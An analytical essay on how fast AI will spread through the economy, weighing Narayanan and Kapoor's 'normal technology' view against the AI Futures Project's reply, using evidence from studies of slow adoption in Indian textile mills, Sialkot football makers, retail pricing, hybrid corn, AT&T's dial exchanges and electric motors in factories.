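Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from work where mistakes have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend. Most of the systems relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and more modern methods were rare or absent. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to test a complicated model for every situation in which it will be used. They cite a tool sold by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

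The sepsis tool is an odd example of slow diffusion, because hospitals did adopt it and it did not work. Its failure suggests that caution about such tools was justified, so it supports missing capability as an explanation for non-adoption as much as it supports friction. Narayanan and Kapoor believe in both explanations. They also argue that tests overstate what models can do in real jobs, as *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, explains. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and tests little of the rest of a lawyer's work.

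*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, forecasts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. It adds that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to this view. One of its examples is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. A better computer would not fix that, because the obstacle is an institution that has trouble changing.

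In the year and a half since the essay first appeared, some evidence has supported the claim that reorganisation is slow. McKinsey found in 2026 that, outside a small group of high-performing companies, only about a quarter of respondents had redesigned their workflows around AI. Narayanan (2026) said in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that this last stage takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where programmers took up AI early. He compared today's hope for "drop-in replacements" for workers with factory owners' attempts to swap a steam engine for an electric one and change nothing else.

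Software is an important case for Narayanan and Kapoor because it has few regulatory barriers. In their June essay on software engineers, they describe the job as a sandwich of deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone will not automate deciding and delivering. This could be a claim about capability or about diffusion. If AI can't decide what a customer needs, it can't yet do the job, and the adoption delay that Alexander discusses hasn't begun. If it can decide, but the customer wants a person to take responsibility, the barrier lies outside the technology.

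The estimates of ten years and several decades differ partly because they start counting at different points. Narayanan and Kapoor start when researchers invent a method, so they include the years it takes to turn a promising model into something that works in a hospital. Alexander starts only when AI can do nearly all of the work. Someone could consistently believe that large language models will take thirty years from invention to full use and that the last stretch, after AGI, will take under ten.

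### Which adopters set the pace?

In mid-2025, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract worth millions, hire people to install the software and train its doctors. Meanwhile, according to a study the reply cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which they could do without any decision by the hospital. The reply also cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

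The reply shows that the sepsis tool is a poor guide to how chatbots spread. Doctors could not use the specialised predictor until their hospital bought and installed it, but they can type a treatment plan into a general model and get comments immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor chose examples where the buyer is an institution and an error can kill someone or take away their liberty, so there is no reason to expect the same delay everywhere.

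But the figures for doctors and lawyers measure breadth, while the argument about capability is mostly about depth. In the adoption formula, a doctor asking ChatGPT for a second opinion has almost no integration cost, so the practice could spread quickly. But it also saves the hospital almost no labour, because the doctor still sees the patient and makes the decision. To save the $60,000 in the broker's case, somebody has to stop doing the work by hand, and the firm usually has to decide that. Fast adoption by individuals therefore does not show that firms would hand over whole jobs as quickly.

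The AI Futures Project does not think hours of use are the right measure of importance, since Amazon matters a great deal even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. The adopters that matter most in its forecast, *AI 2027*, are AI companies, the government and the military, so the forecast does not require most firms to adopt. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and have strong reasons to use their newest models in their own research. If that research produces superintelligence, the AI could help remove the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. The group concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots or refitted factories.

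Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September guide that this criticism mostly doesn't address their argument. Self-improvement is central to the AI Futures Project's forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe it would remove the delays, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI. Even if a model redesigned itself overnight, the results of a drug trial would still take time. They did not answer the point about aggressive adopters in detail, and said they would return to the speed of diffusion in a later essay.

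*Lab vs. Life* adds that aggressive adopters could speed up the cautious ones. A start-up built around AI from the beginning might undercut established firms and take their customers, much as Uber did to taxi companies while disregarding taxi laws. The broker in the example might then lose its business before it adopted AI. How quickly this could happen depends on the trade. A new translation agency can win clients in a week, while a new hospital needs buildings, licences and patients' trust.

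People who expect capable AI to spread fast have to treat low use as serious evidence that today's models are not yet capable. The AI Futures Project is consistent on this point, since it wrote in 2025 that AI was not yet a full replacement even for paralegals and political staffers. Someone who expects adoption to take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can infer almost nothing either way from four years of data. It is hard to argue both that AGI will spread through the economy within a year or two of its arrival and that use is low today because AGI is already here but firms are slow.

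## Do firms pass up changes that would pay?

If firms are often slow to adopt profitable changes, the slow adoption of AI is weaker evidence that it is unprofitable. It is hard to judge how often this happens by studying AI, because people disagree about how much it would earn a firm. Economists have learned more from simpler changes, such as labelling yarn in a storeroom or cutting panels to a better pattern, where they could measure the gain and then see who made the change. Some of the firms and farmers they studied were losing money through ignorance or neglect, while others had good reasons to reject changes that looked profitable to outsiders.

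### Owners who did not know or had no time

In 2008 a consulting firm telephoned 66 textile companies near Mumbai and offered them free management advice, paid for by Stanford University and the World Bank. Only 17 accepted. Those that declined mostly said they did not need help with management, or that the project would take too much of their senior managers' time (about a day a week).

The offer was part of an experiment reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) and revisited in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018). The 17 firms wove cotton cloth, had about 270 employees each and had typically been in business for 20 years. The consultants listed 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines before they break down and tracking stock. The plants used about a quarter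 of them. Nearly all kept records of faulty cloth, for example, but fewer than a third checked those records daily, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

The consultants spent a month in each of 20 plants and left a detailed list of recommendations. In 14 of the plants, belonging to 11 firms picked at random, they spent another four months helping to carry out the recommendations. Those 14 plants went from using 26% of the practices to using 63%, while the other six added 12 percentage points. Compared with the six, the 14 cut defects by about a third and yarn stocks by about a sixth.

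Bloom and colleagues estimate that the changes raised output by 9.4% and productivity, which also counts the savings in labour and stock, by 17%. They estimate that each plant gained about $325,000 a year, roughly doubling its profit. The changes themselves cost less than $3,000 per firm. The consultants would have charged a paying client about $250,000, which the client would have earned back within a year.

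Bloom and colleagues estimated the profit figure from the changes in defects, stock and output, because the owners would not show anyone their accounts and said they under-reported profits to avoid tax. The owners later copied the new practices to their other plants without being asked, which suggests that they also believed in the gain.

Every two months, the consultants recorded why each plant was not using each of the missing practices. At the start, owners had never heard of about 15% of the practices. Slightly over 45% of the initial non-adoption occurred because owners had heard of a practice but wrongly thought it would not be profitable. Many saw no need for quality control because their cloth was as good as other local firms'. Most did not think preventive maintenance was worth doing, so they ran each loom until it broke. The consultants usually persuaded owners by trying a practice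 on a few machines first.

Even convinced owners often took months to act. They already worked an average of 68 hours a week, and some kept putting decisions off. Lack of money was not the problem, since the average firm invested $880,000 during the two-year project.

The experiment showed that quality control paid at these Indian mills. Someone applying revealed preference to them before 2008 would have concluded that it did not. Economists had a respectable argument for that view: wages in India are so low that it is cheaper to mend faulty cloth than to prevent the faults. The mill owners also had sensible-sounding reasons for rejecting practices they had never tried, which is a reason to be careful with the 42% of non-investing American companies that called AI too immature.

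The consultants went back to all 17 firms in 2017. The helped plants were using 46% of the practices, down from 60% in 2011, and the comparison plants had fallen from 40% to 32%. The most common reason for dropping a practice in the helped plants was the arrival of a new plant manager. Another was that the firm's directors had become too busy. Bloom and colleagues note in the published version of the follow-up that many practices had spread within firms but few had spread between firms in the study.

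The owners also dropped some practices that they decided weren't worth the trouble, such as posting written procedures for each stage of weaving, so the consultants may have been wrong about part of their list. But no plant that adopted preventive maintenance or a systematic record of defects gave it up. By 2017, the firms the consultants had helped ran about 50% more looms per employee than they would have without the experiment. They had also hired more consultants at their own expense, which Bloom and colleagues took as evidence that the owners had found the advice useful enough to pay for more.

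The mill owners needed someone to tell them about the practices they were missing, but some Indonesian seaweed farmers failed to learn from evidence they produced themselves every season. They grow seaweed by tying pieces of it, called pods, to lines in the sea. For *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) asked them about their methods. Almost all had firm views on how far apart to place the lines and the pods and how long to wait before harvesting. But about 85% did not know how big their pods were, and would not guess what size was best.

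The researchers then varied the spacing and size of the pods on the farmers' own plots. The farmers had the spacing nearly right but were far from the best size. Taking part in the trial did little to change their methods, even though they could see the results as the crop grew. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary of how much each pod size had yielded on their plots. The study covered 232 farmers in Bali, according to *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in experiments on poverty.

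Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention has a cost. A great many things could affect a harvest, and nobody can keep track of them all. In a simplified version of the model, farmers watch a factor only if

*chance that it matters × gain if it does > cost of paying attention*

Suppose that watching pod size costs $5 a season in time and trouble, and that getting the size right would add $100 to the harvest. Farmers who see a 2% chance that pod size matters expect watching it to add only $2, so they don't watch. They then cut pods of all sizes without noticing which ones grow best, so they can't learn from any harvest that they are wrong. They lose $95 every season, even though their choice is quite reasonable given what they believe. In the full model, such losses have no upper limit, however little attention costs.

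The model also predicts that people will make these mistakes in the parts of their work that they cannot describe when asked. The same test might be useful for AI. A firm that does not know how many hours its staff spend summarising claims has no good way to judge whether an AI model would save money on that work, and it may never find out, because it has no reason to start counting.

### Workers with a reason to object

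The owners were the main obstacle in the mills, but in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes about 30 million footballs a year, it was more often the workers. The usual ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather by pressing a metal die through them. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2016), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a die that fits more pentagons onto a sheet, using the densest packing known to mathematicians. It saves nearly 7% of the leather cost of each pentagon and about 1% of the total cost of a ball. The industry's average profit margin is 8%, so the saving would raise profits by more than a tenth.

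In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. They expected it to catch on quickly and planned to study how neighbouring firms copied it. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The die worked, and one of the largest firms in the city, to which the researchers had not given one, had bought 40 of them in 15 separate purchases.

When the researchers asked the other firms why they weren't using the new die, they most often answered that their employees resisted. More than 90% of firms in the city pay workers a fixed sum per piece, and the die slows cutters down, at least while they learn to use it. A cutter who earns $150 a month and works a tenth more slowly loses $15, while the owner keeps everything saved on leather. Cutters therefore had a reason to tell the owner that the die was no good, and some did. The firm with 40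 dies instead pays its workers a monthly salary with a performance bonus.

To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded all the owners of the die's benefits. In about half of the firms, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus if they could show the owner that they had mastered the die. The bonus was $150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer, about a month's earnings. Each half contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms where workers were offered bonuses had adopted it, and none of the other 13 had.

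The experiment covered only 26 firms, though the effect remained statistically significant in tests designed for small samples. It can't fully separate the effect of the bonus from that of the explanation that came with it, since some owners may have acted because they now understood why their cutters were complaining. Either way, the obstacle was small compared with the savings it blocked. The median firm stood to save about $413 a month, enough to cover the two bonuses in about three weeks.

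The owners could have changed the pay themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that the owners either did not think of this or expected the savings to be too small to justify the trouble, but the researchers could not tell which. If the trouble was the reason, some of these firms were not passing up a profit, because the return would have been insufficient once the effort of renegotiating everyone's pay was included.

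The first experiment also gives an actual figure for the chance that adoption will be slow even when a technology works, which is hard to estimate for AI. Thirty of the 35 firms, or 86%, made little or no use of a free die in 15 months. Suppose that 95% of firms would have ignored a useless die. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that the die worked should then have lowered that estimate only to about 47% on learning that one firm was not using it. The firm that kept coming back for more dies was much better evidence about whether the die worked than any single firm that did not use it.

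Employees might mislead managers about AI for similar reasons. Someone who admits that a chatbot halves the time it takes to write a report may be given twice as many reports, or lose their job. The motive could easily be stronger than in Sialkot, where the die threatened nobody's job. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, says in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that workers commonly have different interests from owners, and that firms may need to share the benefits of a technology to get honest advice about it. But an employee who complains that an AI tool makes too many mistakes may be right, and a manager who doesn't do the work will find it hard to tell.

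### One price in every shop

Neglect of this kind is not confined to family firms. Most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, even though incomes and local competition vary widely, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow found in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019). In the standard economic model, a shop makes the most profit when

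*price = cost × e ÷ (e − 1)*

where *e*, the price elasticity, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a tin of soup costs the chain $1. Where customers are quick to shop elsewhere and *e* is 3, the best price is $1.50. Where *e* is 2, it is $2. A chain that charges $1.75 everywhere is too expensive in the first place and too cheap in the second.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated elasticities from sales data and calculated that the median chain gives up $16 million a year compared with the best possible prices. Their earlier draft put the loss at 7% to 9% of profits, according to NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018). Price differences between chains were roughly optimal under the model, so chains seem able to choose a sensible overall price level, but they don't do the same for each shop.

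People in the industry often blamed managerial inertia for uniform pricing. They also mentioned the chain's image, which is a more sensible reason. Customers who find the same product cheaper at another branch may feel cheated, and a model based on sales at current prices could easily leave out the harm this does to the chain. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, found that prices are more uniform for some products than for others within the same food category, which a chain-wide habit alone would not explain.

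Uniform pricing may even be the better policy for some chains. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports on a Columbia Business School study of digital camera sales by three retailers in 1,600 local markets. The researchers found that, depending on its competition, a large chain could earn more from one national price than from local ones, possibly because a rival cannot easily draw it into a local price war. If that applies to groceries, part of the $16 million is not profit the chains could have earned. Unlike the mills and the football makers, the grocery chains were not part of an experiment, so nobody has observed how a change in pricing affects their profits.

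### When the outside expert is wrong

The Department of Energy pays for engineers to inspect small and medium-sized American factories and recommend energy-saving projects, with an estimate of what each will cost and save. Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, found that plants adopt about half of these projects. Anderson and Newell compared the projects each plant accepted with those it rejected, so that differences between plants would not distort the results. Plants preferred projects that were cheap and paid for themselves quickly, and they responded 40% more to initial cost than to yearly savings.

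In a 2002 draft, Anderson and Newell calculated that most plants wanted their money back within 15 months. A project that cost $10,000 therefore had to save at least $8,000 a year, a return of 80%. A plant with this rule would reject a project that returned 30%, even though a firm that can borrow at 10% would profit from it. The rule was deliberate, since the calculated limits were close to the ones that firms of this size say they use.

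Firms that apply the same rule to AI will turn down many profitable projects. The insurance broker in the earlier example would save $47,000 a year with the more reliable model, or about $59,000 in 15 months. It would therefore reject the project if integration cost $100,000, even though it would be $41,000 better off after three years.

But demanding quick repayment makes more sense if projects tend to save less than promised. If projects typically deliver 40% of what the engineer predicted, a plant that insists on a predicted return of 80% is in effect insisting on an actual return of 32%, which is still demanding but no longer strange for a small business with other uses for its money. Anderson and Newell also found that project features they could not measure affected the decisions. A plant manager might know, for instance, that installing a new boiler would stop production for a week.

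Nobody in that study checked the engineers' predictions afterwards. Researchers have checked similar predictions for American homes, and the shortfall was about as large as the one I just supposed.

The Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest American scheme of its kind, pays for insulation and similar work in low-income households. Engineers' models predicted that such work would save more than it cost, and many people wondered why homeowners did not do more of it. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested the predictions with an experiment in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* The work reduced energy use by 10% to 20%, but the paper's 2015 draft reported that the models had predicted roughly 2.5 times the actual savings, and that the work cost about twice as much as the energy it saved. The average return was about −9.5% a year, even counting the wider benefits to society.

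The researchers found no evidence that families had used the better insulation to keep their homes significantly warmer, a benefit that energy bills would not show. JLC's *Is Weatherization Worth It?*, an account in the building trade press, puts the central estimate of savings at about $2,400 per household over the lifetime of the work.

Families in the programme lost nothing by this, because the government paid. A homeowner who trusted the models and paid the full cost would have lost about half the money. Anyone relying on those models to judge homeowners' choices would have wrongly concluded that they were passing up a good investment, and would have looked for a psychological flaw or market failure to explain why.

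Benchmark scores could mislead people about AI in much the same way, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Insulation is far simpler and more familiar than a language model, yet experts overestimated its savings by a factor of 2.5. An estimate of what AI would save an insurance office could easily be as far off. Managers who heavily discount such estimates may be making a reasonable guess, even if they cannot say exactly what the estimates leave out.

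An accurate estimate of the average benefit can also be wrong for the people who decline. Hybrid maize greatly increases average farm profits in Kenya, yet many farmers do not plant it. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2011) estimated how the benefit varied from farmer to farmer. The farmers whose harvests would have increased the most did not use hybrid seed, because poor infrastructure made it expensive for them to get. A second group gained less but planted the seed because they could get it more cheaply. A third group gained nothing on balance and switched between hybrid and non-hybrid seed from year to year.

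The following made-up figures show how this could puzzle an outsider.

| Farmers | Gain in harvest | Cost of getting seed | Net gain | Plant hybrid maize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from suppliers | $100 | $120 | −$20 | No |
| Near suppliers | $50 | $20 | $30 | Yes |
| On the margin | $20 | $20 | $0 | Some years |

Each farmer in the table is making the right choice, and Suri likewise concluded that the Kenyan farmers' decisions appeared to be rational. An economist could miss this by comparing the average gain in harvest, which is about $57 if the groups are equally large, with the $20 that seed costs near town. The economist would then expect every farmer to plant the seed and wonder what is wrong with those who don't.

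*Filling a niche* (Bird, 2020) gives a further explanation that involves no mistake by farmers: suppliers did not always offer varieties suited to local conditions. With AI, as with the maize, those with the most to gain may also have to spend the most to get it. A hospital with forty years of paper records has a lot of tedious work a model could do, but someone has to scan the records first.

Suri's farmers were right to refuse the seed, even though it was good. The model that the insurance broker turned down was also good. The homeowners' case is less favourable to AI's defenders, because the product did less than its promoters claimed.

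### From mills and farms to large companies

Poor management in Mumbai might be weak evidence about large companies in rich countries. With 270 employees, the mills would be in the top few percent of American manufacturers by size, but they had unusual protection from competition. A 50% tariff kept out Chinese cloth, and the owners trusted only relatives with major decisions, partly because the courts were too slow to deal with managers who stole. A well-run firm could therefore grow only as far as the family could supervise it. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of the leading director's brothers and sons predicted a firm's size much better than the quality of its management did.

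Badly run companies should face more pressure when their rivals can hire professional managers and expand freely. On a five-point scale of management quality, American manufacturers averaged 3.33 and Indian ones 2.69. Yet American companies also differ widely. Bloom and colleagues cite research on plants that make nearly identical products, such as cement and white bread. Plants near the top of the range were about twice as productive as those near the bottom. Location or equipment may explain some of the gap, but competition has not forced every plant to work like the best ones.

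Sialkot is a better test of competition, because its firms sell almost all their footballs in export markets that seem quite competitive. Adoption was still slow there, which is less surprising given how small the gain was. A firm whose costs are 1% too high can survive competition for a long time, much longer than a firm that makes a large mistake.

Large companies should have some advantages in noticing opportunities. They can pay people to look for improvements, and a saving found once can apply to hundreds of sites. The most eager buyer of the football die was one of the biggest firms in the city, although J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the study, reports no general relationship between a firm's size and its use of the die. But conflicts like the one over piece rates may be worse in large companies. A seaweed farmer who makes a change pays for it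 and keeps the gain, whereas in a large company one department may pay for an AI system, a second may have to learn to use it, and a third may get the credit for the savings.

Ignorance accounted for some of the neglect in the mills, but it can hardly explain low use of AI, since executives have heard of ChatGPT. False beliefs about what it can do are a more plausible explanation, especially among people who tried an early version and never went back. Advertising may not correct these beliefs. Bloom and colleagues point out that Indian and American firms constantly hear from businesses that promise to save them money, and so have learned to ignore such offers.

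The studies are most relevant to AI that offers a modest gain, which is what most firms report today. It is quite believable that a company would neglect a tool that saves its staff 2% of their hours, given that grocery chains may be giving up 7% to 9% of their profits through uniform prices. The studies are less relevant to AI that could take over whole jobs. The mill owners did go years without making a change that would have doubled their profits, but they did not know it would, and most of them acted once they had seen it work. None of the seven studies found a large company in a competitive market that knew it could replace half its staff at a profit and did nothing.

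## How long have technologies that paid taken to spread?

Iowa farmers planted hybrid seed on about a tenth of the state's corn land in 1936 and on nearly all of it by 1942. The American telephone company AT&T began converting its network to automatic exchanges thirty years after their invention and took almost sixty years to finish. American factories took more than four decades to replace most of their steam power with electric motors. All three technologies eventually paid, so their histories help to test the premise that firms act soon on a profitable opportunity. They also show how often someone would have been right to conclude from low use that a technology did not work.

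| Technology | Invention or first use | Early spread | Later spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn (share of US corn land) | Affordable method found in 1918 | 0.1% in 1933 | About 70% in 1946, 96% in 1960 |
| Dial telephones (share of AT&T's system) | Automatic switch invented in 1889 | 32% in 1930 | 60% in 1940, 100% in 1978 |
| Electric motors (share of US factory power) | First used in the early 1880s | Under 5% in 1899 | Over three quarters in 1929 |

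### Hybrid corn

American farmers used to save seed from the best ears of their own wind-pollinated corn. In the early twentieth century, plant breeders found that they could get unusually vigorous plants by inbreeding corn for several generations and then crossing two of the inbred lines. But the inbred parents produced so little seed that the method was too expensive until 1918, when Donald Jones crossed two of the resulting hybrids. Farmers could plant hybrid seed in the same fields with the same tools, but they had to buy it again every year because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields much less.

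In the classic study of how it spread, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the figures for each state and district:

*share of corn land in hybrids = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × years))*

The ceiling is the final share of the land planted with hybrids, *a* sets the starting date, and *b* sets the speed. If the ceiling is 100%, hybrids go from 12% of the land to 88% in four years when *b* is 1, and in eight years when *b* is 0.5.

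Much of the difference in starting dates came from when seed became available, not from farmers' attitudes. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains that breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality. Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa reached 10% adoption in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach it until after 1948. In 1940, southern farmers had hardly any suitable hybrid seed to plant.

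Once farmers could buy good hybrid seed, they switched faster where they gained more from it. Griliches estimated that hybrids raised yields by 15% to 20% nearly everywhere, which is worth more on better land. A 15% increase adds 7.5 bushels to an acre that yields 50, but only 3 to an acre that yields 20. These differences, together with the amount of corn on each farm, explained much of the variation in how fast hybrids spread and in the share of corn land they eventually covered. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30% to 60% of corn land because they were not profitable on the poorer fields.

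Griliches concluded that farmers and seed companies had, on the whole, behaved like people trying to make a profit. He predicted that where they seemed not to have, a closer look would show that the change was less profitable than it appeared. His conclusion is about the best historical support for the view that firms adopt profitable technologies.

*The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption* (Sutch 2011) examines the early 1930s, when hardly any farmers planted hybrids, using field trials that Iowa's agricultural experiment station ran from 1926 to 1933. Hybrids yielded more almost everywhere, but by an average of 9.3%, well short of Griliches's figure. On an ordinary Iowa farm, that meant less than four extra bushels an acre, worth about $1.14 at the 1931 and 1932 corn price of 32 cents a bushel. The seed cost about $2 an acre, so a typical farmer who paid full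 price would have lost money despite the higher yield.

The result depends on the price of corn. With seed at $2 an acre, the typical farmer would have broken even at about 56 cents a bushel. Corn had sold for 80 to 85 cents in the late 1920s, but hybrid seed also cost more, about $3.50 an acre for the 1930 crop, so the seed still would not quite have paid for itself.

Farmers changed their minds after the severe drought of 1936. Sutch quotes the head of a seed company as saying that in many parts of Iowa that year, hybrids yielded about twice as much as the other corn on the same farm. Sales soared, and seed companies spent some of the money on breeding varieties that were also much better in normal years. Sutch disputes Griliches's claim that hybrids were clearly superior from the start, but his account supports Griliches's prediction, since it shows that the farmers who waited had a good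 reason.

The farmers who did not wait are harder to explain. Sutch attributes their early adoption to promotion. Henry A. Wallace, who founded the largest hybrid seed company, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933, and in 1936 his department's yearbook advertised gains of "up to 35 percent". If Sutch is right, some farmers adopted hybrids before they were profitable, so use can be as misleading a sign of profitability as non-use. Companies that buy AI because everyone is talking about it may likewise be adopting it before it is profitable.

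Some farmers switched to hybrid corn long before others in the same town, and differences in profit between regions don't explain why. For a study that began in 1942, the sociologist Bryce Ryan sent Neal Gross to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, Iowa, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Ryan and Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that some had started using hybrid seed ten years or more before others. The average Iowa farmer took seven years to adopt hybrid corn after hearing about it, according to Iowa State College Agricultural Extension Service's *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (1955).

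Friction accounts for some of those seven years, but probably not all. By Sutch's figures, a farmer who heard about hybrids in 1930 and adopted them in 1937 would have lost money by planting them in several of the years between. Most farmers also tested the seed on a small part of their land first, often planting a single bushel, which covers about three acres. Griliches thought this was sensible, because it takes longer to be sure of a small difference than a large one, especially when results vary a lot. A farmer gets only one result a year, and a 9% gain is easy to mistake for the effect of good weather.

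Iowa's six years from 10% to nearly full adoption are therefore a useful benchmark for roughly how long a technology takes to spread among thousands of independent businesses when the gain is obvious and they have little else to change.

### AT&T's telephone exchanges

In a manual exchange, a light on the switchboard lit up when someone wanted to make a call. An operator asked for the number and, in a large city, usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other telephone and plugged in a wire to complete the connection. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times she might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour.

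In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to connect telephone calls, allegedly because the local operator was sending his calls to a competitor, the operator's spouse. In the later version of his system, each turn of the caller's dial sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selector switches at the exchange, one after another, to complete a circuit to the right telephone.

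AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service, but kept working on it. In 1917 it advised its regional companies to install automatic switching in large cities. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

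Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why this took so long at a company that had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew all about the invention. Part of their answer is that nearly everything else in the business assumed that a person would answer when a customer picked up the telephone. Among other things, AT&T had to:

- replace customers' handsets and reissue their numbers and directories;
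- rewire the exchanges, and sometimes put up new buildings for them;
- build equipment that let manual and automatic exchanges connect with each other;
- find new ways to time calls, write bills, and help callers who were lost or in an emergency;
- teach the public to dial, through newspapers, radio, film shows and demonstrations;
- get regulators to approve new prices, since machines turned wages into capital costs.

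Existing telephone numbers were also an obstacle to dial service. Customers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they couldn't dial a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits, so that someone calling Main 4321, for example, could dial M-A-I and then the number. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service might not have been possible without this change.

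They also found evidence of the reorganisation in census records. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities switched to dial, and compared telephone workers in those cities before and after the switch with workers in cities that had not switched. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%. The companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and the operators they kept were older on average, probably because the remaining calls were the complicated ones.

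Organisational delay accounts for only part of the ninety years between invention and completion. For much of the first thirty, the machine was not good enough for AT&T, and it took until about 1917 to match operators on speed and accuracy. An onlooker who saw AT&T's crowded switchboards in 1905 and concluded that the automatic exchange could not yet do the job would have agreed with AT&T's engineers. But smaller companies were already using Strowger's system, especially in rural places where they had trouble staffing a switchboard at night and a machine that was worse than a good operator could still be better than no operator.

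No one can say how much of the thirty years was due to interdependence, because AT&T was improving the switch and redesigning the business around it at the same time. Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate the share.

Cost explains most of the sixty years that dial took to spread after 1919. A network of *Q* subscribers has *Q(Q − 1) ÷ 2* possible connections, so an exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. If the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, a machine that makes each connection cheaper saves a hundred times as much in the larger exchange. This surely exaggerates the difference, because operators handled actual calls, not possible ones. But larger cities did tend to switch first, which fits the idea that they had more to save. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities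 in the sample had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

The last places to adopt the machine were therefore mostly small towns where it did not yet pay. Santa Catalina Island had about 2,000 residents when it finally got dial service. Someone who saw in 1930 that two thirds of AT&T's system was still manual could have correctly concluded that the machine was not worth the money in most of the remaining places, but not that it was unable to connect calls.

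AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a company with competitors might have automated faster. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy equipment, because it could use the purchases to justify higher prices. They also note that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. This makes AT&T look less unusual, but state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how quickly competing companies would have automated.

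### Electric motors in factories

A nineteenth-century factory typically had one large steam engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. The shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and a fault in it could stop a whole floor. Owners placed machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several storeys, and the buildings had to be strong enough to carry the weight.

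*From Shafts to Wires* (1983), by the economic historian Warren Devine, describes how manufacturers replaced this system in stages. Many began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor and took the shafts down.

The first stage brought only a modest gain. Suppose power is 3% of a factory's costs and an electric motor halves the power bill. Total costs fall by 1.5%, before counting the price of the motor. The larger gains came from removing the shaft. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved a few feet instead of up and down stairs. They could also use light single-storey buildings, run cranes overhead where the belts had been, and move or stop one machine without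 disturbing the others. They needed a different building to get most of these gains.

Paul David, another economic historian, compared this history with that of computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and did not supply half of it until about two decades later. Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s, and David estimated that the spread of motors accounted for roughly half of the acceleration.

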